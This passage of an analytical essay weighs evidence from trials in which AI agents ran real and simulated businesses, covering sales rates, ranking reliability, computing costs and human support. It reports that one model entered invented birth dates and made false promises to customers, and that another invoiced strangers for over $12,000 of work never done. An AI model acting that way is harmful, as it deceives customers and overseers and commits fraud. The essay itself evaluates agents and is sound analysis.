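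The explanation that profits would have come later is more plausible for some of the businesses than for others. Fable's permit-report service for builders took in $316 from four sales but lost $134, so it needed 42% more revenue from the same spending to break even. Builders need permits all year, and another month might have brought in the difference. Fable's Santa business also made four sales but lost $177, and it had only until Christmas to recover.

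Some evidence also points to low ability. According to Faisal, 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for typical businesses run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, nearly the $1,711 that Fable's businesses spent. They made 11 sales, when about 26 would be expected at the human rate, and bad luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But established shops have reviews and returning customers, so a person's three-day-old website might not reach 4% either.

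### What the ranking can support

The order of the top two models could easily be chance. Fable's average loss was 113 dollars larger than Astra's, but one of Fable's businesses, which printed funeral programmes, lost 503 dollars. Randomly splitting the ten results into two groups of five would produce a gap at least as large about a quarter of the time. The gap between Astra and Neon is more reliable, since fewer than 2% of random splits would match it, but it mostly shows that Neon spent more.

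Neon's results are stronger evidence of poor ability than Astra's. Neon spent 82% as much as Fable but made only one sale to Fable's eleven. Even this evidence is weaker than it seems, because sales depended on the business idea and each model had only five. Astra made no sales, but at Fable's rate of one sale per $156 spent, its five businesses together would have been expected to make only about three. An overseer therefore learns little from the trial about Astra's ability to sell.

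The losses are strong evidence on the narrower question of whether the same model's next business will make a profit within 77 hours. Suppose an overseer began with a prior equivalent to having seen one profitable business and one unprofitable one. After five losses, she should put the chance of a profit at one in seven. If she treated the three models as alike, 15 losses would lower that chance to one in 17. Her estimate should not fall quite that far, because all 15 businesses traded in the same holiday week and may have shared some bad luck. Neither figure applies to a business that runs for a year.

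Results differ in a longer test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which models run a simulated vending business for a year. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, leads with an average final balance of 15,515 dollars. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about 63,000 dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The simulation differs from MMM-Bench in too many ways to show that the longer period alone explains the different results, but it allows time for an investment to pay off.

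The trial also produced evidence about honesty that the ranking does not reflect. Neon completed tasks that the other models sent to a person, but it twice entered invented birth dates on forms and promised customers things it did not have. Fable refused to give a false birth date. An overseer choosing between them should give that difference more weight than the $53 gap in their average losses.

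Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar test in which each agent received 300 dollars, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. Most chose to sleep for over half the time, one of them for more than 40 hours without a break. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than 12,000 dollars of work it had not done. The researchers voided the invoices, but if a few people had paid first, Qwen could have topped a ranking by profit.

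Those agents also used about 2,800 dollars of computing, or 400 each, which was more than their starting budgets. MMM-Bench leaves out computing costs, even though at the café they were large enough to use up a whole day's sales. An owner should subtract them before comparing an agent with a person or a fixed rule, since a cheaper model that sells slightly less may make more profit.

### Overseers with other reasons to be patient

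Andon Labs took part in all four cases, and its decisions are a poor guide to where an ordinary owner should set her removal threshold. A café that loses money can still be worth keeping open for the research it produces and the attention it attracts. Anthropic sells the model that ran its office shop and gained from learning how to improve it. Taylor inferred the cost of firing from how rarely boards do it. Using that method here would give a misleading estimate, because it would count the value of the experiment as reluctance to remove the agent.

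Publicity may also distort the record. The baristas in Stockholm displayed Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers, and the press then reported on them. News stories rarely mention routine correct orders, so a reader who knows the café only from the press will overestimate how often Mona made mistakes. An overseer would make the same error if the café's staff logged only her mistakes.

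Human help makes an agent's results overstate what it would earn alone. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened. Anthropic's staff also had to rescue Claudius from awkward deals during the profitable phase. An owner who plans to leave her agent unsupervised should therefore start with a lower estimate of its earnings.

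None of the shops had a comparable shop run by a human. Andon Labs could create a comparison by having Mona and a human manager run the café in alternate weeks, with the same staff and as little carryover of prices as possible. If weekly results varied by 300 dollars, as in the example shop, each manager would need 18 weeks to bring the standard deviation of the difference between their averages down to 100 dollars. Even after those 36 weeks, a gap of 200 dollars a week would be only just distinguishable from luck.
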